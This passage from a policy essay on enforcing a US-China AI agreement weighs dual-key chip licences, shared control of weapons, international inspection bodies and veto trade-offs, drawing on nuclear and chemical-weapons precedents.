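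With licences, the number of signatures has the opposite effect. Either government can stop a chip by refusing to sign if its licence needs both signatures, but both must refuse if one signature is enough. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a single signature to protect against abuse, since only a consensus of the major states could then disable anyone's chips. But China could then keep renewing the licences of a hidden cluster, whether its own or a client's. If a licence needs signatures from two of three key holders, it takes two holders to keep a chip running and two to stop it.

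The key holders also have to keep the keys safe. If an attacker destroyed every copy of a necessary key, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in different places. Licences would last for days, to give the holders time to restore a broken connection or, if necessary, deliver new licences on a storage device. A chip would also lose its remaining allowance whenever it lost power, so after a blackout a country would need new signatures to restart its data centres, even during a crisis with the other partner.

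Petrie would build the public keys into the circuits so that nobody could alter them. This would also stop the partners from replacing a key holder in existing chips. If Switzerland changed its policy or withdrew, its key would still work in millions of chips.

The partners could also divide the power to start a frontier training run among several key holders, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes. The draft agreement has a similar rule that uses written approval instead of keys. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Either country could therefore hold up the other's permitted research, though refusing permission for a new project does much less damage than shutting down a working data centre.

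Nobody has yet built such a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no prototype of control by several key holders, and it lists unresponsive key holders as an unsolved problem. Banks and software companies already use multiple signatures, so the cryptography should be easier than making the chips tamper-resistant.

### Why missiles and hackers are different

Dual keys suit chips because the lock is inside the target. If China's chips contain a sound lock, American officials cannot remove it remotely. But the owner of a missile or a hacker's computer could remove a lock on it or use other equipment.

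The partners could create a small joint force whose weapons could be used only if both countries turned their keys, as Britain and the United States did with Thor missiles. This would restrain the joint force but not the forces each country controls alone. It might still be useful politically, because if both governments had promised to attack AI projects only through the joint force, nobody could pass off a separate American attack as joint enforcement.

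Governments can also put locks on weapons to control their own officers. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. American officials wanted Soviet weapons to have similar protection, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, described American safeguards in a public speech, partly in the hope that Moscow would copy them.

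According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union, helped by earlier contact between experts. Similar cooperation with China and Pakistan did not follow, even though circumstances seemed to favour it. RAND attributes this partly to the lack of earlier contact. American officials also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which might increase the overall danger.

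China asked the United States for help with nuclear weapon locks in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration reportedly refused because helping might have revealed too much about American warheads. In 2007 the New York Times reported that legal restrictions had kept the United States from giving Pakistan the locks, and that Pakistani officials suspected American equipment might contain a secret "kill switch". Chinese officials raised the same suspicion about Nvidia's chips.

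The country that owns a weapon holds all the codes to its permissive action link, so the link does not work as a dual key. This made the technology easier to share, because it gave the United States no power over Soviet weapons. American and Chinese officials could similarly exchange ideas for preventing junior officers, or AI models, from starting an attack without permission. This would reduce accidents but would not protect either partner from an attack ordered by the other's leaders. Pakistan's case suggests that reliable locks also carry a risk, because a government that has them might feel safe keeping its tools ready to use at any moment.

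### Letting an international body act

The partners could let an international organisation operate some of the tools. Its staff could hold the chip register, issue licences and carry out inspections without passing everything to Washington and Beijing. Under the earlier treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the agency would keep information about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. Article X of the later draft gives both sponsors all the agency's information. UNMOVIC shows that governments can give inspectors more independence after a scandal, though its inspectors still depended on governments for intelligence.

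In 2013 and 2014, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the United Nations oversaw the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons under a plan that the United States and Russia had negotiated. An American ship neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals, and Chinese and Russian warships helped escort the cargo. Each country's contribution helped with the removal but was of little use against the other two. However, Syria had agreed to the removal under threat of an American attack, and it kept some chemical weapons and used them later.

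Cooperation broke down when investigators began to assign blame. A joint UN and OPCW team found Syrian government forces responsible for several chemical attacks, and in 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The following year OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, bypassing Russia's veto. China and Russia both opposed the decision.

An international body could handle registers and licences much more easily than hacking and bombing. It has no air force, so it would have to borrow aircraft from a member, which could later use them for its own purposes. If the body built its own team of hackers, both partners would worry about whom the team answered to and would try to recruit the hackers.

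### Notice, bases and forbidden targets

Each partner could warn the other before it used a tool. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia (originally the Soviet Union) to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, most of which are tests. The joint warning-data centre planned for Moscow, which never opened, would have added information about launches as they happened.

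If one partner warns the other before an attack, the warning may reach the target. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base where Russian personnel were present. It alerted the Russian military shortly beforehand, which helped avoid Russian casualties. Press reports suggested that Syrian forces had moved people and equipment out before the missiles arrived. If the United States gave China a day's notice of an attack on a data centre in a country friendly to China, the owners might have time to copy their model and send it abroad. An hour's notice would make that less likely, but it would give China little time to check that the missiles were heading where the United States said.

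Limits on the number and location of forces are easier to check. The Montreux Convention of 1936 limits the total tonnage of warships that countries without a Black Sea coast may keep in that sea. The ships must leave within 21 days, and Turkey, which controls the entrance, receives advance notice. In 1997 China agreed with Russia and three Central Asian neighbours to limit their forces within 100 km of their shared borders.

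A force for joint enforcement could be small, because it would have few targets. A force with enough bombs to destroy three hidden sites could do little against a country with hundreds of data centres. A limit on new weapons would therefore protect the partners from a military build-up in the name of enforcement. It would not reduce their existing forces, which neither government would want to give up for an AI treaty.

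The partners could also put some targets off limits, starting with systems that control nuclear weapons. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) provides unclassified material on cyber threats to these systems so that American and Chinese experts can discuss them. Scher and colleagues' staged plan starts with a related promise by both countries not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other essential services.

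An agreement between India and Pakistan offers a precedent for such a rule. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and every January since 1992, even through several military crises, they have exchanged lists of the sites the agreement covers. But a list of nuclear command systems would be much more sensitive than a list of reactors, and commercial data centres may also do some military work. The partners would probably have to prohibit intrusion into certain kinds of systems instead of naming sites. An intruder might then not learn that a system was forbidden until after entering it.

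### Expiry dates and deleted data

Permission to use a tool could end on a fixed date, so that an operation against one third party does not become permanent access. Stuxnet's designers programmed it to stop spreading after 24 June 2012, but they could have released a new version without that limit. An expiry date in a chip licence is stronger because the chip can enforce it.

Control over a tool depends partly on what happens by default when permission to use it expires. The mandate for the chemical weapons investigation in Syria lapsed unless the Security Council renewed it, so Russia could end the investigation with a veto. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed this default. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously violating the deal, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use a veto to protect Iran.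 Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. China and Russia had both accepted the procedure in the deal, but they refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so removing their vetoes did not secure their cooperation.

The partners could also promise to delete data and give up access after each operation. The best precedent is the 2010 agreement between the United States and the European Union on records from SWIFT, the bank messaging company. American officials must link each search to terrorism and delete unextracted data within five years. The European Commission appoints an overseer who works in Washington and can block searches.

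In 2013, journalists reported, based on Edward Snowden's documents, that the NSA had also been secretly accessing SWIFT's network. The European Parliament called for the agreement's suspension, but the Commission said it had found no evidence of a breach. An overseer can block only the searches that go through the official system, and nobody can prove that a file hasn't been copied. It is safer not to collect sensitive information at all. Failing that, the partners could encrypt each address in the chip register so that opening it required both their keys. Inspectors would then open one address at a time, and neither government would hold the full list.

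### What a veto costs

If each partner could veto use of the tools, it could protect its clients as well as itself. China could stop the United States from shutting off Chinese chips, but it could also veto action against a forbidden project in a country it wanted to keep as a friend. If either partner could act alone, neither could shield its clients from enforcement, but each could also use the tools against the other.

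Whether each partner should be able to act alone or should need the other's consent depends on how much they trust each other. Suppose that when each can act alone, a partner's benefit from stopping third parties is 10 and its added exposure to betrayal is 100. A veto shields some clients, which lowers the benefit to 7, but it also cuts the exposure to 40. If q is the chance of betrayal, letting each act alone is worth 10 − 100q to a partner, and a veto is worth 7 − 40q. The two are equal when q is 5 per cent, so partners who think betrayal is likelier than that should prefer the veto. These numbers are also invented, and someone who thinks one shielded project could kill everybody would put the benefit under a veto far below 7.

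Consultation also takes time. Article XI gives an accused member up to five days to explain itself. Even if the Council then approved an inspection immediately, the host could take another day to open the site. In six days, 10,000 H100s running at half speed could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the draft's limit on training.

This delay may be less dangerous than it looks because the ceiling is deliberately low, which gives the partners time to consult before a hidden project reaches the frontier. The same cluster would need more than nine days to match the training of DeepSeek-R1, a model people have used since early 2025 without catastrophe. The partners would have less time if the cluster were larger or its owners had much better algorithms.

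As a compromise, either partner could pause a suspected cluster alone, but both would have to agree to shut it down permanently. The draft's thirty-day emergency changes to technical limits work similarly. A pause might last three days and cover at most 10,000 chips at a time. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's signing key inside a tamper-resistant processor that numbers everything it signs, and the same processor could enforce the limit. The United States could then interrupt a small part of China's AI industry but could not disable the whole industry overnight.

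### If the partnership collapsed

Each design would leave the partners in a different position if they fell out.

| Design | Protection for each partner | Speed against a third party | After a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner acts and the Council reviews it later | Very little, since the attacker may be able to block the review | Immediate | Both keep their weapons and lose the rules |
| Both sign each shut-off order | Strong, but only against shut-off | As fast as the slower government, or never for its clients | Chips keep running and nobody can stop them |
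| Both sign each licence | Weak, since either can refuse | Whatever time is left on the licence | All licensed chips stop |
| Either signs each licence | Strong against shut-off | Works only if both refuse | Chips run while one government keeps signing |
| Two of three sign each shut-off order | Good while the neutral holder stays independent | Usually fast, even against clients | The neutral holder can side with either partner |
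| An international body acts by majority vote | Depends on the other members | Probably days | The body might survive if enough members stay |

At worst, all licensed chips would stop, including those that run hospitals' software. Chips could instead slow down when a licence ran out, an option that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions. Aarne and Petrie would like flexible hardware-enabled guarantees to fall back on basic rules that allow ordinary uses but not frontier research. They expect this to be very hard to build at first.

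Aarne and Petrie also use a simple model to ask when a partner would break an agreement to restart the race. They give continued cooperation a value of 1. W is the value of winning a race, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as zero. The agreement holds if

W × (1 − p) × w < 1

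If W is 1.5 and p is 10 per cent, neither side gains by breaking the agreement unless its chance of winning, w, is at least 74 per cent. When both sides can respond quickly, w should be close to 50 per cent and the agreement holds. But if China had secretly learned to bypass the locks on its own chips, it could stop America's chips by refusing to sign new licences. If this raised China's chance of winning to 90 per cent, breaking the agreement would be worth about 1.2, and China would gain. A shared licence can therefore be more dangerous than no licence if one side can bypass the locks.

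The partners could limit this risk by introducing shared control gradually. Petrie and colleagues suggest that rivals take turns placing binding limits on some of their devices. If the United States and China each added 2 per cent of their chips per round, a tenth would be under shared control after five rounds. A partner that discovered cheating then could still freely use the other nine-tenths of its chips.
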